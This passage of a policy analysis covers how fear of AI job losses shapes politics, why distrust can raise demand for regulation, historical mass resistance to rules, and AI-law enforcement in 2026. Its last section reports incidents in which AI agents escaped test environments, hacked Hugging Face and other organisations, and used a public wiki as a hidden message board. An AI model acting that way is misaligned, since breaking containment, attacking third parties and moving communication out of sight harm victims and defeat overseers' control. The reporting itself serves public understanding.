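| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech made people want more government action but did not noticeably change their willingness to sign. The optimistic speech made people less willing to sign, which accounts for most of the gap of almost four points between the two groups. Without a neutral group for comparison, the researchers might have concluded from that gap that fear of job losses mobilises people.

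The gap is also in the opposite direction to the result from Granulo and colleagues, whose participants were less willing to engage after reading about job losses. Both results could be right, since signing a petition is only one form of engagement. The politician's promise to protect workers may also have kept people from feeling that politics was useless. If so, a forecast of job losses would discourage people mainly when nobody in power seems to have a solution.

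The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by about 11 points in Italy and 6 in the United States, but had no significant effect in Germany. It also made people over 65 almost 7 points more willing to sign a petition. But Battiston and colleagues tested about a dozen groups, and with that many tests one or two results can look significant by chance.

None of these effects seems to have lasted. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, so people had other political news to think about. Reading one speech is also a weak test of what years of news about layoffs might do. Battiston and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the government, political parties,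 unions and technology magnates, but their main results cover only policy preferences and petitions.

Some warnings about automation don't worry people. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which participants read that experts expected machines to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The researchers gave three groups different dates for this and a fourth group no date. Only the group given the most distant date, 2060, worried significantly more about losing their jobs. The researchers suggested that people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim that it would happen soon.

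Politicians may also gain less from fears about AI than from other economic fears. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring or immigration. This may help explain why party leaders said so little about AI in the campaigns the researchers examined.

People can change their politics without fearing for their own jobs. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 working-age British adults direct experience of generative AI. These people became more positive about the technology and did not see their own jobs as more at risk, but they also supported more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the speeches changed what people wanted from government but not how likely they thought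 they were to lose their own jobs. Both results suggest that people react politically to what they think AI will do to society, regardless of what they expect for themselves.

### Who thinks the system is rigged

Survey results in *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) are consistent with this. In June and July 2026, Jacobs and the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Only 14 per cent of Britons expected ordinary citizens to benefit from AI's economic effects.

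Jacobs wanted to explain why workers displaced by earlier technologies turned to populist parties even in countries with generous welfare benefits. His explanation is that a job provides more than pay. In his model, the income a person would need in order to give up a job willingly is

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α

where M is their pay, N_W is the value of the job's other rewards, such as purpose and company, and N_NW is the value of the same things in life outside work. Dividing by α, the value the person places on an extra unit of money, turns the difference into a sum of money. If a job pays £30,000 and its other rewards are worth £6,000 more to the worker than those available outside it, a benefit of £30,000 would leave that person £6,000 short. In the survey, 20 per cent of workers said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary.

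Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers by what they rated most important in a job. A third valued the work itself most, for reasons such as a sense of purpose, while 26 per cent put pay and benefits first, 23 per cent the community at work, and 17 per cent social status. He expected people who valued more than pay to react more strongly to the threat of AI.

About 1,500 of the British workers also answered questions about institutions. One question was whether "the economic and political system is rigged to serve the rich and powerful", and another was whether they wanted to burn down or dismantle broken political institutions. Each figure below shows how many standard deviations higher people scored on these questions if they were one standard deviation more pessimistic about AI and jobs. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

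| What the worker values most | Expects AI to take own job: system is rigged | Expects AI to harm jobs in own industry: system is rigged | Expects AI to harm jobs in own industry: dismantle institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 0.03 | 0.21* | 0.10* |
| The work itself | 0.01 | 0.23* | 0.14* |
| Community | 0.03 | 0.15* | 0.09 |
| Status | 0.01 | 0.30* | 0.00 |

Workers who expected AI to take their own job were no more likely than others to think the system was rigged or to want to dismantle institutions. Those who expected it to harm jobs across their industry were more likely to think the system was rigged, whatever they valued most about work. The link between this expectation and wanting to dismantle institutions was weaker, and was clear only among those who valued pay or the work itself most.

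One reason for the difference is that many people who expect AI to take their job are optimistic about AI. Among workers who expected to be replaced, about half of those who valued something other than pay most thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with only 23 per cent of those who valued pay most. Some of the optimists may expect to move to a better job.

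These links are modest. A figure of 0.2 means that someone one standard deviation more pessimistic than average would be at about the 58th percentile for believing the system is rigged, instead of the 50th. Workers' values, their pessimism about the industry, and personal details such as age and income together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in their answers.

The British results also give little support to Jacobs's theory about different kinds of worker. He reports that the belief that the system was rigged rose most steeply among people who valued more than pay. But the difference between them and workers who put pay first was close to zero on average, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. At an average level of worry about their own jobs, workers who put pay first were keener to dismantle institutions than those who valued the work itself.

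The theory has better support in the four-country data, where Jacobs asked whether AI would be good or bad for the country's politics. Greater pessimism about jobs in respondents' industries went with more negative answers, and this link was stronger among workers who valued something other than pay. However, Jacobs accepts that part of the overall link arises because people who are gloomy about AI in one answer tend to be gloomy in the next. Expecting AI to harm politics is also different from distrusting existing institutions.

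People who expected harm to jobs were no more likely to support right-wing or populist parties either. Among people who valued status or the work itself, those more pessimistic about their industry were less likely to intend to vote for such parties. In Britain, pessimists who put pay or the work itself first were more in favour of economic redistribution. Many of these people apparently thought the system served the rich and wanted the state to do more about it.

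Jacobs says his data cannot show causation because he surveyed people only once. Fears about AI may have made them distrust the system, or people who already distrusted it may have expected AI to make things worse. An anxious or pessimistic temperament could also produce both attitudes. Even what people value about work may depend on the job they have, since someone in a dull, insecure job has little reason to name anything except pay. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same workers over several years, ideally through a wave of layoffs.

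### Support for regulating AI

Fear about jobs can also increase support for AI rules. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. They asked how a company's adoption of generative AI would affect profits, prices, product quality, wages, hiring and workers' skills. They then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers.

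The largest group, at 37.5 per cent, thought AI would replace workers' skills, cut wages and hiring, and make products worse and more expensive, while companies profited. Another 33.5 per cent thought it would mostly make workers better at their jobs. About 17 per cent didn't know what to expect, and 12 per cent thought it would make little difference.

Participants could choose up to three of ten government policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular across the groups. People who thought AI would replace workers were more likely than the optimists to choose taxing and regulating AI, and to choose reducing immigration. They were also more likely than the optimists to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 in the United States, and for the left-wing New Democratic Party in Canada. Support for AI rules among worried workers may therefore come from both the left and the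 right. This study also shows only a correlation, and many people who chose regulation may have wanted rules to protect jobs, without thinking about dangerous models.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly about safety. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In all seven countries, people on average agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as risky agreed more strongly. Trust in government, political ideology and occupation made no significant difference.

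Each person also compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

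People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal roughly 61 per cent of the time. The preference was weakest in China and India, and in China it was not statistically significant.

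People cared much less about who would write the rules. Their preference for governments over technology companies was about a quarter as large, and they chose the government proposal roughly 53 per cent of the time when a pair of proposals offered that choice. For AI at work, where job losses are the obvious worry, they had no clear preference. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology.

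People with little confidence in government were no less likely than others to say that AI requires regulation, at least after the researchers accounted for differences between countries and for people's other attitudes. This is evidence against one part of the fear about AI and jobs, namely that distrust makes people oppose AI rules.

But the survey question did not mention who would regulate AI or how. Someone with no faith in their government might agree that AI requires regulation while hoping that a court, an international body or the companies themselves would provide it. The researchers also controlled for how risky people thought AI was, which could hide an indirect effect of trust. If distrustful people see AI as riskier and want more regulation for that reason, the analysis would attribute their support to perceived risk rather than to distrust.

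### Why distrust can increase demand for rules

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) argued in *Regulation and Distrust* that people who distrust others want more regulation, even if they know the government is corrupt. In their model, some people behave well when they run a business, while others harm everybody else, for example by polluting or selling dangerous products. The officials who enforce the rules may take bribes, but voters still choose regulation if they fear dishonest businesses more than they fear corrupt officials.

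As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 companies, and each dishonest one causes harm worth 10. A regulator would cost society 300 in delays and bribes, and would prevent only half of the harm.

| Dishonest companies | Total cost without regulation | Total cost with a corrupt regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 300 + 100 = 400 |
| 80 | 800 | 300 + 400 = 700 |

People who think 20 of the companies are dishonest would be better off without the regulator, while those who think 80 are dishonest would want it, even though they know it takes bribes and misses half the harm. Both groups have the same low opinion of officials and disagree only about how many companies are dishonest.

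In the model, distrust can then sustain itself, because people who grow up expecting others to cheat have less reason to behave well. A society can remain stuck with low trust, heavy regulation and widespread corruption, although the model also allows for a society with high trust and light regulation. Aghion and colleagues found that countries with less trust had more regulation, and they used surveys from countries leaving socialism to study how beliefs and the role of the state changed together. Comparisons between countries can't prove that distrust caused the regulation, since history or poverty might explain both.

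If the argument holds for AI, job losses could lead to stricter laws by making people angrier with AI companies, even if people also lost faith in government. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey fits this, because far more Americans wanted AI carefully managed than had confidence in the federal government to do it.

The seven-country survey fits the argument less well. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who distrusted technology companies were no more likely to support regulation than people who trusted them. This result may again hide an indirect effect through perceived risk, since people who distrust AI companies have a good reason to think AI is risky. The Brazilian preference for company rules is harder to reconcile with the argument, which implies that people will put up with a bad government because they fear bad companies more. Aghion and colleagues may have had in mind ordinary businesses,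 which officials can inspect without much expertise, whereas people may doubt that officials understand AI at all.

A law passed because people distrust companies may still be poorly enforced. In the invented example, the regulator was worth having when 80 companies were dishonest, but it still let half of the harm through. Voters might support a demanding law on AI safety testing but refuse to pay for the expert staff needed to check the tests, because they assume the agency would waste the money.

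### From opinions to obedience

People may therefore want strict AI rules while doubting the officials who would enforce them. None of these studies measured compliance, so we do not know how such people would behave when a rule applied to them. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to obey rules that match their preferences, but they base this on earlier research and did not test it in their survey.

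The petition offered by Battiston and colleagues is the closest thing to a record of behaviour. Almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign one, but only about 3 per cent did so when given the link at the end of the survey, or roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would. Signing took little effort, although it meant leaving the survey and adding one's name to a public website. Since so few people followed through on a petition they chose themselves, statements about dismantling institutions are a poor guide to how many would break a law.

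The surveys also cover the general public, few of whom work for companies bound by AI safety rules. An engineer at one of these companies may strongly support a law requiring companies to report accidents, but stay quiet about an accident their employer has hidden because they don't trust the agency to act on the information or protect their job.

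## Past cases of mass resistance to taxes and safety rules

People who tell a survey that the system is rigged usually still pay their taxes and obey speed limits, but occasionally a large part of the public refuses to comply. Protesters in France wrecked speed cameras in 2018 and 2019, millions of people in Britain did not pay the poll tax of 1989 to 1993, and Americans kept making, selling and buying alcohol under Prohibition. Mass unemployment did not start any of these revolts, and each government eventually gave up at least part of what people objected to.

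### France's yellow vests

On 1 July 2018, the French government lowered the speed limit on secondary roads from 90 to 80 km/h. The pollster Ifop (2018) reported that 71 per cent of people had opposed the plan that January, and 78 per cent in rural areas. Motorists were also angry about fuel prices, which had been climbing since 2016, and about a rise in diesel tax due in January 2019.

The gilets jaunes protesters organised on Facebook and wore the yellow safety vests that French drivers must keep in their cars. *The origins of the gilets jaunes movement* (Boyer, Delemotte and colleagues, 2020) counted 788 planned blockades for the first day of action, 17 November 2018. The interior ministry estimated that about 300,000 people took part. Violence peaked in Paris on 1 December, and nine days later President Emmanuel Macron announced a €10 billion plan to calm the protests. The government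 also cancelled the tax rise.

Boyer and colleagues compared protest activity across France's employment zones, areas where most people both live and work. After accounting for other differences between zones, they found no significant link between unemployment and protest, but zones with more roads affected by the lower speed limit had more blockades and more members in yellow vest Facebook groups. Wage inequality and long commutes were also linked to more Facebook activity, but not to more blockades. This fits sociologists' accounts of the protesters as mostly poorly paid workers rather than people shut out of work. The findings are only correlations, and some do not hold when the researchers measure protest per resident instead of per square kilometre.

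If AI lowers wages without destroying many jobs, unemployment figures could therefore miss the people most likely to protest.

Some yellow vest protesters in France thought speed cameras existed to take money from the poor, according to Mediapart. In January 2019 the interior minister said that members of the movement had vandalised almost 60 per cent of the cameras. Much of the damage was paint or tape. In *Dégradations des radars automatiques*, the member of parliament Fabien Gouttefarde (2018) asked the ministry for exact figures. Its answer, published in 2021, lists 24,160 cases of light damage over four years, 1,948 badly vandalised cameras and 1,663 destroyed ones. But nearly a quarter of all fixed cameras were destroyed between November 2018 and March 2019. Even a camera covered in paint is useless until someone cleans it, and CNN (2019) cited an estimate that about half the network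 had been out of service at some point by December.

The government also collected €209 million less in 2018 than the €928 million it had expected, and may have lost another €455 million in 2019, according to The Connexion's *France speed camera damage ‘cost €660m and death rise’*.

France's official road safety observatory, ONISR, made two estimates of how many deaths the vandalism of speed cameras had caused by June 2019 (*Bilan à 12 mois de la mesure d’abaissement de la vitesse maximale*, 2019). The higher estimate, 150, comes from comparing two periods. In the first four months of the new limit, roads outside towns (excluding motorways) had 118 fewer deaths than the average for those months in 2013–17, or about 30 a month. Over the next eight months, with cameras out of action, the reduction was only 11 a month. However, October 2018 alone accounts for 61 of the 118, and September had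 three more deaths than average, so 30 a month is an unreliable baseline. The lower estimate, 40, assumes that the benefit of the new limit shrank as speeds gradually rose again. Neither method can separate the effect of the missing cameras from the effects of other changes that winter.

Most drivers seem to have kept to lower speeds even though a minority of people had disabled much of the enforcement system. Average car speeds fell by 3.9 km/h after the limit changed, then rose by about 1 km/h once the vandalism began. By November 2019 they were again 3.7 km/h below their original level, according to ONISR's *Bilan à 18 mois de la mesure d’abaissement de la vitesse maximale* (2020), although the ministry did not finish replacing the destroyed cameras outside motorways until the end of 2020.

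The French government later retreated, letting local authorities restore the 90 km/h limit on some roads. *Relèvement de la Vitesse Maximale Autorisée à 90 km/h sur certaines routes* (Ledoux, Malagutti and Salathé, 2024) studied the effect on deaths. According to The Connexion's *Isère to restore 90km/h speed limit on 3,000km of roads*, the road safety observatory ONISR has linked the change to 74 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 13.1 per cent on the roads concerned. Supporters of the higher limit dispute the link, and Isère, in the French Alps, plans to restore the 90 km/h limit in January 2027.

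Concessions did not make people trust the government's next proposal either. In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, Douenne and Fabre (2022) surveyed French people about a carbon tax whose revenue the state would share equally among all adults. Douenne writes that it would have left 70 per cent of households better off, but only 10 per cent of people supported it. Most wrongly expected to lose money, and information changed their beliefs only slightly. A government that waited for a revolt before offering workers a share of the gains from AI might meet the same disbelief.

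Disruptive protest can also win the government some sympathy. *The Gilets Jaunes* (Boyer, Delemotte and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a blockade raised the vote share of Macron's party in the 2019 European election by 0.4 percentage points on average. The gain came mainly in places that already favoured Macron, and it shrank or disappeared where blockades had led people to form new Facebook groups.

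### Britain's poll tax

Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the poll tax in Scotland in April 1989 and in England and Wales a year later. Officially called the Community Charge, it replaced a local property tax with a charge on nearly every adult, set at the same amount for everyone in an area. Rebates reduced the bill for people on low incomes, but even the poorest usually had to pay a fifth of it.

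People objected mainly to the tax itself. Unemployment had been falling for several years when it began, and many people with secure jobs thought a flat charge was unfair. The new bill was also a hardship for poorer households, so some people refused to pay while others were unable to. An unpaid bill looks the same in either case, so it is hard to say how much of the non-payment was protest.

In England and Wales, a council could not deduct unpaid poll tax from someone's wages or send bailiffs until magistrates had issued an order against that person. Councils sent out millions of summonses, and campaigners encouraged people to turn up and contest them. The courts could not keep up, like the regulator in the earlier example that could handle only ten cases a year.

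Non-payment can also spread from person to person. In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson model people who weigh both their own reasons to pay and what others do, and find that poll tax evasion changed over time broadly as the model predicts. If people pay partly because their neighbours do, an unpopular tax can keep damaging compliance after the government has scrapped it. In an earlier version with the same title, they report that councils enforced local taxes more vigorously when a close election gave one party a majority, so enforcement depended partly on local politics.

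A London demonstration against the poll tax turned into a riot on 31 March 1990, and Thatcher resigned that November, partly because of the tax and partly over Europe. The next government announced in March 1991 that it would abolish the poll tax. It raised value-added tax from 15 to 17.5 per cent to pay for lower poll tax bills in the meantime, and in April 1993 it introduced council tax, which depends largely on the value of a home, as the replacement. Most households paid the new tax, so the people who revolted had not been rejecting local taxation in general.

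### US Prohibition

Prohibition took effect in January 1920. The National Law Enforcement Officers Memorial Fund's *The Wickersham Commission and its effect on Prohibition* explains that the law banned making, selling and transporting alcohol, but not drinking it. People could therefore drink legally while their demand kept an illegal industry in business.

President Herbert Hoover appointed a commission under George Wickersham, a former attorney general, to study the enforcement of Prohibition. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) describes a decade of prosecutions for corruption, some of which involved the police and prosecutors of whole communities. It also found drinking in homes, clubs and hotels, including at parties given by people "of high standing and respectability". Authorities seized 15,370 distilleries and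 more than 1.1 million gallons of spirits in 1929, which Bourbon Veach's *Wickersham Commission* (2025) describes as a small part of what was on the black market. The commission concluded that the government could not enforce the law without enormous spending.

A majority of the commission still opposed repealing Prohibition. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2*, the commission's report described so many problems with the law that it helped the case for repeal. Some politicians had given up on enforcement long before. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and left most of the work to federal agents.

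Economic hardship played a different part in Prohibition than in the other two cases. Americans broke the law on a huge scale during the 1920s, when jobs were mostly plentiful. The Depression later gave campaigners for repeal a new argument, that legal breweries would employ people and pay taxes. Repeal followed in December 1933. Job losses from AI might similarly have little effect on whether companies obey safety rules, but make politicians more willing to drop a rule that the industry blames for slowing investment.

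### How AI safety rules differ

The three revolts were against rules that applied to ordinary people or to products they wanted. The table compares those rules with two kinds of AI rule.

| Rule | Who must comply | Can officials see a violation? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French speed limits | Tens of millions of drivers | Yes, where there are cameras or police | Drivers, including many protesters |
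| Poll tax | Nearly every adult in Britain | Yes, if the person is on the register | The people who objected to it |
| Prohibition | Producers and sellers, from criminal gangs to households | Often not, because customers rarely complained | Drinkers and their suppliers |
| Safety duties on frontier developers | A few companies | A missing report, yes; a skipped test, often not | The companies that workers may blame |
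| Safeguards on open-weight models | Anyone who downloads a model | Rarely | The users themselves |

There are too few frontier developers to overwhelm the courts as millions of poll tax cases did. A skipped safety test is harder to detect than an unpaid tax bill, but officials know which developers to inspect, whereas an illegal still could be in almost any cellar.

Whether public anger weakens or strengthens enforcement may depend on whom the rules burden. A driver who disables a speed camera avoids fines, and someone who ignores a tax bill keeps the money, so disobedience gives both some relief from what angered them. A worker who has lost a job to AI gets no such relief when a developer skips a safety test. Weak enforcement would help the company that the worker blames. The kind of anger that led people to destroy speed cameras in France could lead people to demand more AI inspectors.

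This depends on people seeing the rules as a restraint on companies. They may not if the rules take away a free model they use for work, or if a company blames regulation for raising its prices. Prohibition placed its legal duties on producers and sellers, much as AI laws place most duties on developers, but the public wanted the product and sided with the suppliers. Many people who worry about AI and jobs also use AI every day, and their attitude to a rule could depend on whether it affects them more as workers or as customers.

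Anger at AI companies may also have other targets than safety, such as the data centres that people have already protested against.

### An unpopular safety measure that survived

These three cases are well known because the rules failed, so they are a poor guide to how often unpopular rules fail. Boyer and colleagues list several protests against Macron's government in 2017 and early 2018, over taxes, labour law, railways and university admissions. Some drew up to several hundred thousand people, and none changed the government's policies. But most of these reforms, unlike speed limits, gave individuals little opportunity to disobey. None of the three cases involved a small group of large companies, so the studies of chemical plants and pulp mills are better evidence about how frontier developers would behave.

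France's speed cameras are an unpopular safety measure that survived. The country began using them widely in 2003, and Blais and Carnis (2015) linked the programme to a 19.7 per cent fall in traffic deaths. After the yellow vest protests, the government replaced destroyed cameras with ones mounted 2.6 metres above the ground. In *La protection des radars fixes*, the interior minister told Cazenove, a member of parliament, that police watched the sites vandals attacked most and that courts had jailed some repeat offenders. The ministry told another member, Lelouis (2023), in *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars* that damage had fallen to about its 2016 level by 2022.

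The cameras survived partly because the government had the money to rebuild them and because they work without drivers' cooperation. People also became less hostile to the 80 km/h limit after living with it. In ONISR's surveys, support rose from 30 per cent in April 2018 to 42 per cent in October 2019, while opposition fell from 40 to 23 per cent. Before the change, the limit's strongest opponents expected it to add 5 to 10 minutes to a journey, but they later estimated 2 to 5 minutes at worst. Measurements of commuting routes found an average delay of about one second per kilometre, or half a minute over 30 kilometres. The concession on fuel tax may also have improved people's mood.

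AI developers are less likely to change their minds in this way, because they can calculate what a safety test costs before a law requires it. They also don't get the direct protection that drivers get from slower traffic. No AI regulator yet has an equivalent of the speed camera, which can catch a violation without the driver's cooperation.

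## How AI rules have been obeyed, delayed and weakened so far

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Since then the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and California has sued it. These are the first real tests of whether governments can enforce safety rules against a frontier developer.

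### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most capable models, also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Requests for information |
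| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Control the risks of AI used in areas such as hiring and medical devices | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher for large companies | Mostly national authorities | None, because the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Investigation of OpenAI, and a lawsuit that includes a public nuisance claim |
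| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general | None, because the law takes effect in January 2027 |
| New York City's hiring law | Audit hiring software for bias every year and post the results | $1,500 per violation | City consumer and worker protection department | Very little |

For a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. Such a company takes in about $385 million a week, so losing 1 per cent of one week's sales to a delay would cost it more than a California fine. If it obeys SB 53, fear of the fine is probably not the main reason.

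According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer can break SB 53 by failing to publish a required document, making a false statement that the law forbids, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own safety framework. The last rule makes a company's safety promises legally binding, which also gives the company a reason to promise less.

### The EU's first cases

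Companies have had to follow the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish violations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company for answering a request falsely or incompletely. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

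The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, mostly ones that weren't already talking to the office informally. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in dealings with the office, had found its approach very cooperative until the requests went out.

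In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By early December the Commission had officially only asked questions, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January.

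Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. Euronews also asks whether the law applies to models that escape from tests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If that argument fails, the companies may have done something dangerous without breaking these EU rules.

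It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported another incident on time. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Its leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks by then. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but it wouldn't say when.

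The Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, about one for each company that received a request in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to oversee the handful of developers that train the most capable models, especially since the Commission can bring in outside experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency has begun testing models from both companies. But a few dozen people cannot watch everything that thousands of engineers do inside these companies.

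### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. In late September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence. Bonta sued the company in November. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

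Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. If a court agrees, this will be a clear case of a frontier developer resisting a public authority. But a company that expects a lawsuit has an ordinary legal reason to hand over as little as possible, and nothing about the dispute suggests that OpenAI's managers had lost faith in California's government because of job losses.

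California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, calling it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). This is an old legal claim that states have also used against polluters and opioid makers, and it doesn't depend on an AI law. The case shows that a determined attorney general can act against an AI company even where specific AI rules are weak. Such suits are slow, though, and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

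SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under the law, a company must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, but only if the model also makes a catastrophe more likely. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent could break into several companies without reaching any of these thresholds.

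### Promises and published reports

Before these laws existed, governments relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

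These scores measure what companies disclosed better than what they did. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, so many of the 11 probably had security measures they didn't describe. But when outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise, the company is under little pressure to keep it.

Several civil society groups complain in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that even the AI Act's most demanding legal duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

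A published report can also mislead without outsiders noticing. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast AI research at the company was accelerating. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data that the public and most regulators don't have. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

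METR's finding doesn't establish that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone or broke a law. It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up research, and the pace may have changed quickly. Anthropic is also the developer that let METR investigate, and other companies' reports might contain similar errors that nobody has had the access to find.

### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on how ordinary businesses respond to an AI rule comes from New York City. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a yearly independent bias audit of software that largely decides whom to hire or promote. They must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

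Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit results and notices to applicants. The students found audit results from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

The other 95 per cent were not necessarily breaking the law. Some probably didn't use such software, and the law lets employers judge whether their software influences decisions enough to count. An employer can avoid the audit by concluding that a human makes the final choice. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or disobedient, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

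The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about the law, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The department had checked the websites of 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

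An employer in New York therefore faced only a small fine, and was very unlikely to receive it. The employer also had little to gain by complying, since a published audit might reveal bias and invite a lawsuit. Becker's model of deterrence predicts widespread non-compliance under these conditions, even among employers who completely trust the city government. People who never learn that software rejected them don't know to complain, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

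### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in producing the technical standards that explain how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

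Independent evidence supports the second reason. The deadline for telling the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had done so. With so many countries unprepared, companies might have faced strict supervision in one country and none in another.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, also called for a two-year pause, arguing that the EU's rules were unclear and overlapping and made it harder for Europe to compete. Their argument about standards was a good one, because a medical device company that designs its testing before the standard exists may have to do the work twice, which a small firm can less easily afford than a large one.

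Postponement also disadvantages companies that prepared early. They spent money that their competitors saved, and they may wait next time. Under Levi's theory, people comply if they expect others to, so repeated delays could reduce compliance in this way without any loss of public trust. Delays also leave people rejected by biased software without the protection they were promised.

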